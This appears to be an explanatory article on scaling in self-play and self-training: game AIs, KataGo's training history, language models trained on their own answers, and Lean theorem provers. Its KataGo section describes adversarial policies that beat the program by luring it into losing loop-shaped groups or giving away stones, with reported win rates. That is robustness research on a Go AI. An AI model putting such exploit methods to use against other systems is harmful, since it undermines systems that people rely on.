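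Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every legal position. The Connect Four networks came very close to being champions but were not experts.

Zhou and Riis also studied Nim, a game in which self-play does fail. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short calculation solves the game. If the heap sizes are written in binary and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. With heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, or 001, 010, 100, 100 and 011, each column contains two ones, so the player to move loses.

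The AlphaZero-style program handled small versions of Nim, but its progress degraded badly as Zhou and Riis added heaps, and they put its limit at fewer than ten. Changing one heap by a single counter can reverse who is winning, so seeing all the heaps but one gives no information about the result. In Go or chess, a partial view of the board is still informative, so a poor network can be roughly right and improve from there. In Nim, a poor network's evaluations are guesses, which misdirect the search and lead to poor training targets. The learning curve therefore flattens far below perfect play, although a program of a few lines can play Nim perfectly.

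### Common positions and larger networks that play worse

The smooth curves in Connect Four and Pentago may come from the way positions repeat. Every game of Connect Four starts from the empty board. If players move at random, one game in seven passes through each position after the first move, and one in 49 through each position after the second. Each move makes positions seven times as numerous and a seventh as common, so a position's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank by frequency. Word frequencies follow the same pattern, known as Zipf's law.

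Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, also found Zipf's law in the games of their trained networks, where a position's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank raised to a power between about 0.8 and 1. The networks evaluated common positions best and rarer ones progressively worse, even though the rare positions tend to come late in the game, when a solver needs far less time to work them out. This makes sense if a larger network has room for more positions but each additional position comes up less often and so adds less.

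To test the connection, Neumann and Gros varied how randomly the networks chose moves in rated matches. This changed how often positions occurred, and the exponent for network size changed with these frequencies, even over a range in which the networks picked the best moves just as often. The relationship wasn't the straight line that a similar theory predicts for language models, and they don't have a full theory connecting position frequencies to Elo.

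In two other games, Oware and checkers, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware is a game of sowing and capturing seeds, and checkers also removes pieces as play goes on. Networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings in Oware, so perfect play doesn't explain the decline there. Oware's compute exponent in the 2022 experiments was also low, at 0.37.

In games where pieces are captured, the number of possible positions grows after the opening but shrinks again as the board empties, so many games finish in the same few endings. In Oware, the 160 or so most common positions were all openings, but endings made up more than 80% of the positions ranked below them. Larger networks evaluated the endings better and the openings worse. During training, the largest network's error on openings first fell and then rose again, while its error on endings kept falling.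 The gain on endings was worth less than the loss on openings, because search can handle a nearly empty board by brute force.

A bigger network and more compute don't guarantee a stronger player, and Neumann and Gros suspect that the training targets are responsible. The likely result of an opening changes as the players improve, while the result of an ending hardly does, so the network has to keep relearning openings and may lose some of its capacity to do so. Simply removing late positions from the training data doesn't solve the problem. In 2022 they had suspected the input format instead. They fixed a similar failure in a toy problem by accepting a new network only if it beat the old one, a safeguard that AlphaGo Zero had and AlphaZero dropped.

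### Games without an opponent

An agent can also learn without self-play, from its own attempts at a single-player game, with the game's score as the verifier. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, October 2026) reports such experiments from Google DeepMind, using agents without tree search on Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a game of survival and exploration.

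Every agent played the same 1,024 reserved game instances so that it could be given an Elo rating without playing an opponent. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on an instance won that "match", and a tie counted as half a win. Ratings were then fitted to the results, with random play set to zero.

The best rating rose by about 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. These slopes correspond to exponents of 0.60 and 0.56, so an agent with twice the compute of another would outscore it about 60% of the time. These values are strikingly close to those for Connect Four and Pentago, but that may well be a coincidence, because outscoring another agent on the same level is a different task from beating an opponent who can counter your moves.

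Zheng and colleagues put more weight on prediction than most earlier studies did. They fitted the lines to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations and then trained larger agents to check them:

| Game | Predicted Elo at 10¹⁸ | Best Elo at 10¹⁸ | Predicted Elo at 10¹⁹ | Actual Elo at 10¹⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1,152 | 1,111 | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 2,043 | 2,088 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

An error of about 80 points after a hundredfold extrapolation is quite good. Both of the largest runs fell short of the prediction, though, and the Craftax result looks less reassuring over the last step alone. Agents of the fitted law's recommended size gained about 123 points between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ operations, compared with the 224 that the line predicts. This could be the start of a plateau, or the recommended size or settings may no longer have been the best. Zheng and colleagues tested only one configuration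 at 10¹⁹, so we can't tell which.

Average reward, the usual measure for such games, was much harder to predict. In Starpilot a line fitted the smaller runs well but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it didn't even fit the smaller runs. Game designers choose how many points each achievement is worth, so a small improvement in skill can bring a large jump in reward, or none. Elo avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. But readers can't tell from a rating of 2,186 what the agent can do, so they still need the reward. The largest Craftax agent reached 54.0% on the benchmark, against a previous published best of 20.6%, after training on 135 billion frames instead of 4 billion.

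Craftax also has a range of compute where the usual relation between compute and network size does not hold. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, fell behind it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and was ahead again by 10¹⁵.

Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the reversal came from a change in what the agents were learning. Agents first learned to fight enemies, which is relatively easy, and later learned to enter the dungeon, which brings more reward. The first level's door is open from the start, so fighting there is optional. Success at fighting fell as success at entering the dungeon rose. They suggest that replacing one skill with another needs less capacity than adding a skill, so the larger network's capacity briefly mattered less than the extra experience the smaller network gets for the same compute. The success rates fit this explanation.

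The straight Elo line for Craftax begins at 10¹⁵ operations, where the reversal ends. Someone who had only the runs below that point would have been wrong about which network to scale up.

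## KataGo: years of self-play in one Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that has trained on its own games, with interruptions, since 2019. Its creator, David Wu, used the same loop as AlphaGo Zero, in which a network guides a search and learns to imitate it. KataGo's developers publish the rating, training days and number of training positions for networks from every stage of a run, so we can calculate slopes that we could only estimate for AlphaGo Zero.

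### Gains per day and per doubling of data

KataGo's third run lasted from December 2019 to June 2020, with 157 days of training. It began with a small network of 6 blocks, which is cheap to run, and moved to larger ones as they overtook it. KataGo's tables rate the networks by games against each other at 1,200 simulations per move. The last two columns below are calculated from those tables:

| Days | Network | Elo gain | Per day | Per doubling of data |
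|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1.75 | 6 blocks, then 10 | 904 | 904 | 680 |
| 1.75 to 7.5 | 10 blocks, then 15 | 792 | 138 | 690 |
| 7.5 to 15.5 | 15 blocks, then 20 | 447 | 56 | 780 |
| 15.5 to 38.5 | 20 blocks | 334 | 15 | 310 |
| 38.5 to 117 | 20 blocks | 236 | 3.0 | 225 |
| 47 to 64.5 | 40 blocks | 104 | 5.9 | 380 |
| 64.5 to 117 | 40 blocks | 177 | 3.4 | 290 |

Between the first row and the last, the gain per day fell by a factor of about 270, but the gain per doubling of data fell by a factor of only 2.3. For this reason, Wu (lightvector on Go forums) told users in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* to extrapolate ratings against the logarithm of the data.

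The first three rows mix network sizes, which makes the early slope look steeper. The developers kept training the 10-block network after a larger one had taken over self-play, which shows what it would have gained without the switch. It gained 580 points from 67 million to 204 million positions, or about 360 per doubling, even though stronger networks were now generating its training games. The gain in moving from 10 blocks to 15 was 690 points per doubling, so roughly half of it came from enlarging the network.

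Within a single network size, the gain per doubling of data still declined, from 310 to 225 points for 20 blocks and from 380 to 290 for 40 blocks. Each training position also took more computation to produce. KataGo generated about 41 million positions a day early on but only 6 million a day towards the end, despite going from 28 graphics processors to 46, because larger networks take longer to run. The gain per doubling of total processor time fell from about 740 points in the first row to about 180 in the last. The gain from doubling compute therefore shrank more than the gain from doubling data, although 180 points is still slightly more than the 150 per doubling that Jones found for Hex.

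### A plateau that ended when the learning rate fell

The 40-block network's rating fell from 1,698 on day 129 to 1,690 on day 145. The 20-block and 30-block networks stopped improving too. The 40-block network then gained 229 points, reaching 1,919 on day 157, because the developers had lowered the learning rate.

The learning rate sets how far each batch of examples moves the network's weights. Suppose a program only has to learn how often Black wins from one position, and the true answer is 60%. After each game it updates its estimate v by

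new v = v + η × (z − v),

where η is the learning rate and z is 1 if Black won and 0 otherwise. With η = 0.1, the estimate covers half the distance to the right answer in about seven games. But it never settles, because every new result moves it again, and it typically stays about 11 percentage points off. With a learning rate one seventh as large, the typical error falls to about 4 points, but covering half the distance takes about 48 games. A high rate therefore suits the early part of training, when there is a long way to go, and a low rate brings out precision that the high rate was hiding.

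A real network has millions of weights, but the trade-off is similar. The developers cut the rate sevenfold for the 40-block network, dividing it by 3.5 and then by 2. They cut it fourfold for the 20-block network, which gained 106 points.

The 40-block network gained its 229 points while the amount of data grew by only 7%. At the earlier slope of 290 points per doubling, the same gain would have taken about 130 more days of self-play. A training setting had caused the flat stretch, so extrapolating from it would have led to the wrong conclusion that KataGo was near its limit.

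The plateau is harder to interpret. Data grew by just 10% between days 129 and 145, so at the earlier slope, the expected gain was only 40 points. The developers had also begun experimenting with outside data after day 117, with mixed results, and those experiments may have slowed progress. They are confident, however, that the lower learning rate caused the jump that followed.

The developers can't keep cutting the learning rate indefinitely. A very low rate makes the network slow to learn from new games, and each cut leaves less noise for the next one to remove. In his 2019 run, Wu cut the rate to a tenth only for the last day and a half, to make the final network as strong as possible.

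### Fifty times less computation

That 2019 run lasted 19 days. Its target was ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo, using a better method, surpassed ELF after about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly one-fiftieth of the computation. In a match with 1,600 simulations per move, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF's final network.

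The saving came from many changes, and Wu measured six of them by removing one at a time in two-day training runs:

| Change | Slowdown without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point of the board | 1.65 × |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60 × |
| Inputs and small optimisations specific to Go | 1.55 × |
| Varying the amount of search from move to move | 1.37 × |
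| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 × |
| Forcing the search to try more moves, then removing the bad ones from the training target | 1.25 × |

The first change gives the network more feedback from each game. In AlphaZero, a game of several hundred moves ends in a single win or loss, and the network has to infer which part of the board was responsible. KataGo's network also predicts who will own each of the 361 points, so an error in one corner produces a correction for that corner.

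KataGo also addressed the shortage of game results by varying how deeply it searched. A deep search gives good training targets for moves, but it slows games down, which leaves fewer results to learn from. KataGo initially ran 600 simulations on a quarter of moves and 100 on the rest, and learned move choices only from the deep searches. This averaged 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 simulations per move, so the same compute produced about 2.7 times as many games as running 600 on every move.

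The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Their effects may not simply multiply, and Wu found that some mattered more as training went on, so two-day tests may underestimate them. Starting with small networks probably also saved a lot of computation. In an interview with Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that DeepMind had deliberately kept AlphaZero simple, which left many easy improvements for others to find.

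Later improvements to KataGo's private runs were much smaller. Wu's first serious run used up to 35 processors for 7 days. The 19-day run overtook it after three and a half days on at most 28 processors, reducing processor time by a factor of at most 2.5. The December 2019 run overtook the 19-day run in 12 to 14 days on 28 processors, and the developers estimate that it learned 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently. With only three runs, it's hard to say whether the easy gains were running out.

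Better search can also raise playing strength without further training. Lightvector's *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* reports that search improvements in version 1.9.0 added about 75 Elo points with the same network. A later version stopped analysing the same position twice when different move orders led to it. KataGo's *Releases* puts the gain between zero and nearly 100 points, depending on the hardware and settings.

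### The public run since 2020

In November 2020 the developers opened a new training run to volunteers, who generate games on their own computers. The run started from the last networks of the previous one. By April 2024 KataGo had collected 60 million games and 3.0 billion training positions, and had released 732 networks. By mid-November 2026 the totals were 106 million games from 1,520 users, 5.4 billion positions and 958 networks.

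KataGo's self-play had generated about 6.5 billion positions by the time of the latest network, including those from the earlier run. That is 5.3 times as many as in June 2020, or about two and a half doublings in six years. The total doubled five and a half times between the first and last days of the 2019–20 run. At the mid-November 2026 pace of 24 million positions a week, the next doubling would take more than five years. Even if each doubling still added 290 points, more games alone would add only about 55 points a year.

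KataGo's rating graph does not reliably show yearly gains in practical strength, because it compares networks at equal numbers of simulations, which gives larger networks more compute. The developers estimate that each doubling of speed adds 150 to 250 points, which allows a rough correction.

On day 117 of the earlier run, for example, the 40-block network was 158 points ahead of the 20-block one. It takes about twice as long per simulation because it has twice as many blocks of the same width. Subtracting 150 to 250 points to correct for this puts it between 8 points stronger and 92 points weaker at equal time. After the learning-rate cuts, its lead was 274 points, or 24 to 124 with the same correction. Earlier in the run, a post in the forum thread *KataGo V1.3* had also recommended the 20-block network for people with slow computers, although it trailed by about 120 points at equal search.

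The public run has changed networks several times. In January 2022 it began using a 60-block network for self-play, a size lightvector had earlier judged not yet worth the extra compute. An 18-block network with a new internal design then matched the 60-block network's strength while running faster. In November 2022, a user in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* (2022) tested an early 18-block version against the strongest 40-block network at one second per move. The 18-block version scored 65 points out of 100, a lead of about 127 ± 74 Elo. Both sides had equal time, so this gain doesn't need to be corrected for network size. A 28-block network followed in May 2024. It was slower, but stronger than the 18-block network at equal time.

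In March 2026 KataGo added a 28-block network that an outside researcher had trained with a new optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's weights based on its errors. The developers adopted the network for rating games. Its training data came mostly from games that the public run already had, so training with the new optimiser got more out of existing experience.

The biggest redesign came in August 2026, when self-play began switching to transformers, the type of network behind large language models. KataGo's earlier networks were convolutional. Most of their layers combined information only from neighbouring points, so information about a fight in one corner had to pass through many layers to reach the other side of the board. A transformer layer can connect any two points directly. By mid-November the highest-rated network was a transformer, although the developers had said in September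 that training problems were probably still limiting the new networks' performance.

### What the rating misses

All these ratings come from games between KataGo networks. The scale starts at zero for random play, and one of the 40-block networks from the public run was rated about 13,227. That number means little by itself. As lightvector explains, a lead of 1,150 points means that one player beats a second three to one, the second beats a third three to one, and so on through six steps. Nobody has measured the implied 750-to-1 advantage directly, and an error in any step shifts every rating above it.

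In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one while receiving a two-stone handicap, as the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). In the deciding game, Shin had five hours, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The handicap was worth about 18.5 points, and Shin won by 11.5. Three games are too few to give a precise rating, but after gaining thousands of Elo points through self-play, KataGo could still lose to the best human player when he had two extra stones and much more time.

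A rating can also hide a weakness that all the networks share. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. The program lets KataGo surround one of its groups with a loop of stones, then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. Wu told Go Magic that every other Go program people were able to test had much the same weakness.

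The likely cause is a rule of thumb that works almost everywhere else. A group in Go is safe if it has two eyes, which are empty points that the opponent can't fill. An eye is usually false, and gives no protection, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails for a group that loops back on itself, because two apparently false eyes can keep it alive. Such loops are rare in self-play, so a network has few examples to learn from. Its opponent is a copy that misjudges them in the same way, so it has no incentive to create them. Wu adds that nobody fully understands why networks make this mistake.

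A program can learn rare positions through self-play if its games start from them. Wu tried this with problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a collection from the early 1700s. The problem centers on a huge group that looks easy to capture but that the opponent can't safely take. A program trained on normal games misjudges it badly. After half a week of self-play that always began from this position, KataGo was finding promising moves that Wu had not seen in earlier human analysis.

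The developers used a related remedy for loops, adding hand-made positions based on the attack to KataGo's training from December 2022. According to Wu, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But loops can combine with other features of a fight in too many ways for added examples to cover them all.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) looked for KataGo's remaining weaknesses. They retrained the attacker against KataGo's strongest network of December 2023, and it won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move and 27% when KataGo used 65,536. They also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations but stopped working when KataGo searched much more deeply.

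KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the attacker against a network from May 2024. The retrained attacker used larger loops and won 56% of games at 65,536 simulations. More search and more examples had made some attacks harder but had not removed the weakness. People can exploit it too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, used the larger loops to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations on the third attempt.

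The switch to transformers is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the same researchers trained a transformer-based Go program to just below superhuman strength. The original attack still worked against this program, and a retrained version of the attack beat it consistently.

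## STaR and its successors: language models trained on their own correct answers

The improvement curve of a language model that learns mathematics from its own answers tends to flatten much sooner than KataGo's. The model usually works through a fixed list of problems and can learn only from the ones it solves, whereas KataGo can always play another game and reach positions it has not studied.

### The STaR loop

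Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, worked with GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion parameters. Each round had four steps:

1. The model read a few worked examples, then wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each training problem.
2. A program compared the answers with the known ones and kept the reasoning that had led to a correct answer.
3. The model retried the problems it had got wrong, this time with the correct answer as a hint. If the new reasoning reached that answer, the program kept it but deleted the hint, as if the model had worked without help.
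4. The researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-J on everything they had kept, which means that they trained it further on these examples. The resulting model started the next round.

The hint makes the task easier because the model can reason backwards from the answer. One example question is where people put grapes just before checking out. Given the answer "grocery cart", the model only has to explain why it is correct.

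In the simplest experiment, GPT-J learned to add numbers of up to five digits. Its accuracy on two-digit sums started below 1% and reached 32% after one round with hints. After 16 rounds, it correctly answered 89.5% of sums across all lengths. Without hints, accuracy rose in stages, because the model made little progress on sums of one length until it was good at sums one digit shorter.

The other two experiments used CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of word problems from grade-school mathematics:

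| Test | Before training | Without hints | With hints | Training problems used, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 36.6% | 68.8% | 72.5% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K | 3.1% | 10.1% | 10.7% | 28.7% |

The GSM8K results took 36 rounds of training without hints and another 10 with them. Hints contributed only 0.5% of the training problems, so GPT-J could rarely write working that reached the correct answer, even when given that answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model of similar size released two years later, surpassed these results before any training of this kind, scoring 91.6% on GSM8K.

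### Why the supply of newly solved problems shrinks

Zelikman and colleagues explain that, without hints, improvement ends when the model stops solving new training problems. Suppose a model has 1,000 problems and solves 600 in the first round, 150 more in the second and 50 more in the third. If every later round added a third as many as the one before, the total would level off at 825. The other 175 problems would never supply training data, and the model would train almost entirely on problems it could already solve.

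Real runs also leave out a large share of the problems. When Singh and colleagues trained PaLM 2, the model found at least one correct solution to only about 5,000 of the 7,500 mathematics problems.

More attempts per problem can raise the plateau. At a success rate of 1%, 32 attempts give a 28% chance of at least one correct solution and 128 attempts give 72%. At 0.1%, the chances are 3% and 12%. A problem with a tenth of the success rate needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of being solved. If the unsolved problems were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of success rate, each tenfold increase in attempts would add the same number of newly solved problems, giving a log-linear curve.

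Extra attempts also produce more lucky answers, in which wrong reasoning reaches the right result. Zelikman and colleagues found that more random sampling made GPT-J worse for this reason, and they preferred hints. Singh and colleagues relied on random sampling instead, because hints led to many more lucky answers in their preliminary tests. GPT-J was far weaker than PaLM 2, so a larger share of its correct answers may have been flukes. In both cases the verifier checked only the final answer, so it could not filter out lucky ones.

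Harder problems help if the model can only just solve them. When Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums around round 20, GPT-J quickly got better at the original lengths too, and it solved many sums with nine and ten digits, lengths it had never seen in training. A stronger starting model also helps. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic.

### ReST-EM: better on the training problems, but not on the test

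Singh and colleagues called their version of the loop ReST-EM. PaLM 2 made 32 attempts at each mathematics problem and 64 at each programming problem. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, since easy problems would otherwise have dominated the training data.

On the test set of MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, the larger PaLM 2 model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. Its score on the training problems kept rising by about the same amount each round. In the programming experiment, which used only 2,342 training problems, the test score fell in the second round while the training score kept rising. This widening gap led the researchers to suspect overfitting, and they thought the programming experiment suffered more because its training set was smaller.

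Singh and colleagues also tested whether repeated rounds helped by running a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. That model scored 40.3%, 1.6 points less than three rounds achieved with the same number of generated solutions. The difference is small, and each score comes from only one training run. In another of their tests, a model trained on 4,000 problems did slightly worse than one trained on 2,000, which they attributed to chance variation.

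Starting with a larger model raised scores but only slightly increased the gain from training. On MATH, the larger PaLM 2 model gained 6.3 points and the smaller one 5.9. The smaller model improved more when trained on the larger one's solutions than on its own, probably because the larger one had solved more of the problems.

### rStar-Math: adding search

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined this loop with a tree search, much like the expert iteration in AlphaGo Zero. It used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 747,000 problems with known answers. At each step of a solution, the model proposed several continuations, each with a piece of Python code, and the search discarded those whose code failed to run. Steps that often led to the correct answer earned a high score. The model then trained on the two highest-scoring correct solutions to each problem. A second network learned to tell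 good steps from bad ones and guided later searches.

The data for the first round came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 236-billion-parameter model, so the experience was self-generated only from the second round on.

| Round | Training problems solved | Olympiad-level problems solved | MATH test, no search | MATH test, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 58.8% | – |
| 1 | 60.2% | 21.0% | 69.6% | 75.2% |
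| 2 | 66.6% | 56.0% | 73.6% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 62.2% | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| 4 | 90.3% | 80.6% | 78.4% | 89.4% |

The gain in problems solved rose from 6 percentage points in the second round to 11 in the third and 12 in the fourth. But Guan and colleagues also changed the method. In the third round, the second network began to guide the search. In the fourth, problems that 16 search runs had failed to solve got another 64 runs, and up to 128 if necessary. The table therefore records several shifts of the curve and does not show how much the model would have improved under the original method.

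Gains on the test were smaller after the first round, even as the supply grew. Without search, the model gained 10.8 points in the first round, then 4.0, 2.2 and 2.6. The test had 500 problems, so the last gain equals 13 problems.

With search, most of the improvement came from replacing the network that scores the solver's steps. When Guan and colleagues replaced only that network and kept the solver from the first round, the result rose from 75.2% to 87.0%. Replacing the solver as well added 2.4 points.

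Training stopped after four rounds because most of the problems still unsolved appeared to have wrong answers in the answer key. In a random sample of 20 of them, 19 did. GPT-4 had written many of the unsolved problems. A model gets no credit for correctly solving a problem whose recorded answer is wrong, so more rounds or more search could not have helped much.

### Variety and unfamiliar problems

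A model's test score can rise while the model gets worse in other ways. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for five rounds on four sets of problems. The first round used the solutions supplied with the problems, and later rounds used the models' own answers. The researchers compared training the models to imitate correct answers, training them on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to make the correct one more likely, and alternating between the two.

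Accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, imitation raised LLaMA-2-7B from 41.6% to 53.9%. The stronger LLaMA-3-8B reached a higher plateau but gained less, rising from 66.4% to 69.1%.

Wu and colleagues then gave the first-round model up to 64 more tries at the problems it had got wrong but a later model had solved. It solved nearly all of them. They conclude that the later rounds mostly taught the models to pick correct answers they could already produce. The evidence is weak for the multiple-choice questions, since random guessing among five options will almost certainly find the right one within 64 tries. It is stronger for the mathematics problems, where guessing rarely works.

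Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, found a similar limit with a compressed 4-billion-parameter model that wrote short programs, which a checker could verify exactly. Over three rounds, gains shrank as the room for improvement shrank, and with enough attempts the untrained model overtook the trained one. By contrast, PaLM 2 trained with ReST-EM solved more problems than the original model at every number of attempts that Singh and colleagues tried, although its lead was usually largest with a single attempt.

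In experiments by Wu and colleagues, all three training methods made the answers less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used. This can slow the loop, because a model that always tries the same approach is less likely to find a solution to a problem it has never solved.

They also trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on harder algebra problems from MATH. Accuracy on these problems fell with imitation and with the alternating method. It rose with the method that used pairs, but the gain came from the easier problems, and the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest ones widened.

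Part of the damage may come from training each model further from where the last round left it, as Wu and colleagues did. Singh and colleagues restarted from the original model each round and saw no major losses on 23 other reasoning tasks. When they tried continuing from the last round instead, the model did about equally well on the programming problems it had trained for, but substantially worse on a separate programming test.

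The results also differed for a larger model, LLaMA-2-70B. Its answers became less varied, and its GSM8K accuracy fell after the fourth round, but its accuracy on the algebra problems improved. Wu and colleagues suspect that size made the difference. However, they trained only a small set of added weights in that experiment and left the original model unchanged, which may also have protected its other abilities.

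### Gains in a model that never trained

Many of these comparisons depend on small changes between rounds, and some such changes appear even without training. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds and ran an untrained copy through the same tests. They found seven mistakes that would have led them to a wrong conclusion:

| Mistake | Apparent result | Result of a better measurement |
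|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem | An untrained model gains 6 problems and loses 9 | With 128 answers per problem, it gains none and loses 1 |
| Counting one success as a new ability | Training on majority answers unlocks 14% of unsolved problems | An untrained model appears to unlock 28% |
| A fixed limit on answer length | Learning from a stronger model does the most damage | The trained model writes longer answers, and the limit cuts off 65% of them |
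| Too few problems | Two methods do equally well | The trial produced 24 changes, but a fair comparison needs about 249 per method |
| One training run | Training on majority answers does less damage than STaR | Two more runs reverse the order |
| Ten safety prompts | The model refuses 10 points fewer harmful requests | With 50 prompts, the drop disappears |
| Measuring the noise once | Requiring two successes removes all false gains | Over 110 comparisons, 5.8% remain |

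The first mistake is surprising because a model that always picks its most likely next word should give the same answer every time, but the answer can depend on which other requests the server processes at the same moment. When Xu and colleagues sent the questions one by one, the number of answers that switched between right and wrong fell from 16 to 4 out of 200.

The second is luck. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row, in which case the problem counts as unsolved. In the next 128 attempts, the same model has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once, and the problem then counts as newly solved even though the model hasn't changed.

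Noise of this size can't explain how STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 36.6% to 72.5%. But a difference of about one point between rounds, such as ReST-EM's 41.0% and 41.9%, may not be meaningful.

Some effects remained after Xu and colleagues corrected for the noise. Their version of STaR raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points in all three training runs, on problems chosen because the model solved them about half the time. In one run, the model also lost 106 of 1,163 problems, compared with about 8 for an untrained model. Such borderline problems are easy to lose, so the loss would probably be smaller on an ordinary test.

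They also looked at 22 competition problems that the original model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Self-training reliably improved zero to two of them per run, while training on solutions from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, improved 8 to 11. This fits the idea that self-training stalls for lack of data, since the larger model can supply solutions that the smaller one almost never finds. For the ten problems that the original model never solved, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

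The training was short, with only 256 problems per round, and it used a single model. Xu and colleagues therefore don't claim that self-training can never teach a model to solve new problems. Researchers who report success have mostly used much longer runs of reinforcement learning.

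## Theorem provers trained on their own proofs

A language model that trains on its own correct answers can learn from lucky guesses, and an error in the answer key can make it discard good work. Formal proof largely removes both problems. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user writes a theorem in a precise language and then proves it with short commands called tactics, each of which moves the proof forward. For example, one tactic splits the goal of proving both P and Q into two separate goals. Lean turns the finished proof into a long chain of elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one.

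The Lean kernel can check a proof without an answer key, so a model can practise on any statement it can express in Lean, including statements nobody has proved, and never run out of problems. But the kernel only confirms that the proof fits the statement. If someone forgets a condition when translating a textbook problem into Lean, a correct proof of the Lean statement may not solve the original problem.

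Theorem proving also differs from Go in that a prover has no opponent, as Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*. In self-play the opponent gets stronger as the player does, so the difficulty is always about right. A prover faces a list of statements, and a statement that is too hard doesn't come with easier ones to practise on. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) gives the example of a prover that trains on 100 known theorems and Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The prover would improve until it could prove the 100 theorems and then stop improving, because no small improvement would let it prove Goldbach's conjecture.

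### More training or more attempts

Polu and colleagues started with a 774-million-parameter language model trained on the human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In each round of expert iteration, the model ran one proof search on each of about 25,000 Mathlib theorems. The researchers then retrained the starting model on the human proofs and all the proofs the searches had found so far. Between the first round and the ninth, the number of theorems proved rose from 17,390 to 19,476, and the average proof got shorter.

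Pass@1 on theorems kept out of training rose from 56.3% for the first version of the model to 62.6% for the ninth. The curve was logarithmic, with a gain of about 2 points for each doubling of the number of rounds. If it continued, the model would gain another 6.3 points by the 81st version.

Was the training worth its cost, or would more attempts have done as well? Polu and colleagues ran a second loop in which the model kept searching for proofs but never retrained. It fell behind, even after they credited it with the extra compute that the first loop had spent on training. That credit was an extrapolation and not a separate run. The trained model also kept a lead when both versions had many attempts:

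| Attempts per theorem | First version | Ninth version | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% | 62.6% | 6.3 points |
| 8 | 66.3% | 70.7% | 4.4 points |
| 64 | 72.0% | 75.8% | 3.8 points |

The lead shrinks, as it did for several of the models trained on their own mathematics answers, but at 64 attempts it is still more than half its original size.

The clearest sign of new ability came from problems of graded difficulty. A program generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones in up to six layers, and the researchers supplied proofs for only 100 separate, easy examples. The model proved 6 of the 800 inequalities at the deepest level with retraining and none without it. That is a small number, but the model had no proofs at that level to imitate, so it must have learned to prove them by building on easier ones.

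Gains were smaller on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. Pass@1 on its test set rose from 25.9% to 27.2% after training on Mathlib alone, and to 29.6% when the researchers added the inequalities and 327 exercises that they had translated by hand. The model proved only 100 of the 327, which suggests that many were too hard to help. The full run took about 2,000 days of GPU time, and the resulting model could rarely put together more than two or three non-trivial steps.

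### When almost every attempt fails

Later provers had many more problems to work on. LeanWorkbook contains about 89,000 statements machine-translated from ordinary mathematical language. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) spent more than 20,000 processor-days on expert iteration with this collection, proved or disproved 17% of the problems, and found a log-linear trend between effort and problems solved. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) reports that 98.5% of the compute used to generate those proofs went to failed attempts.

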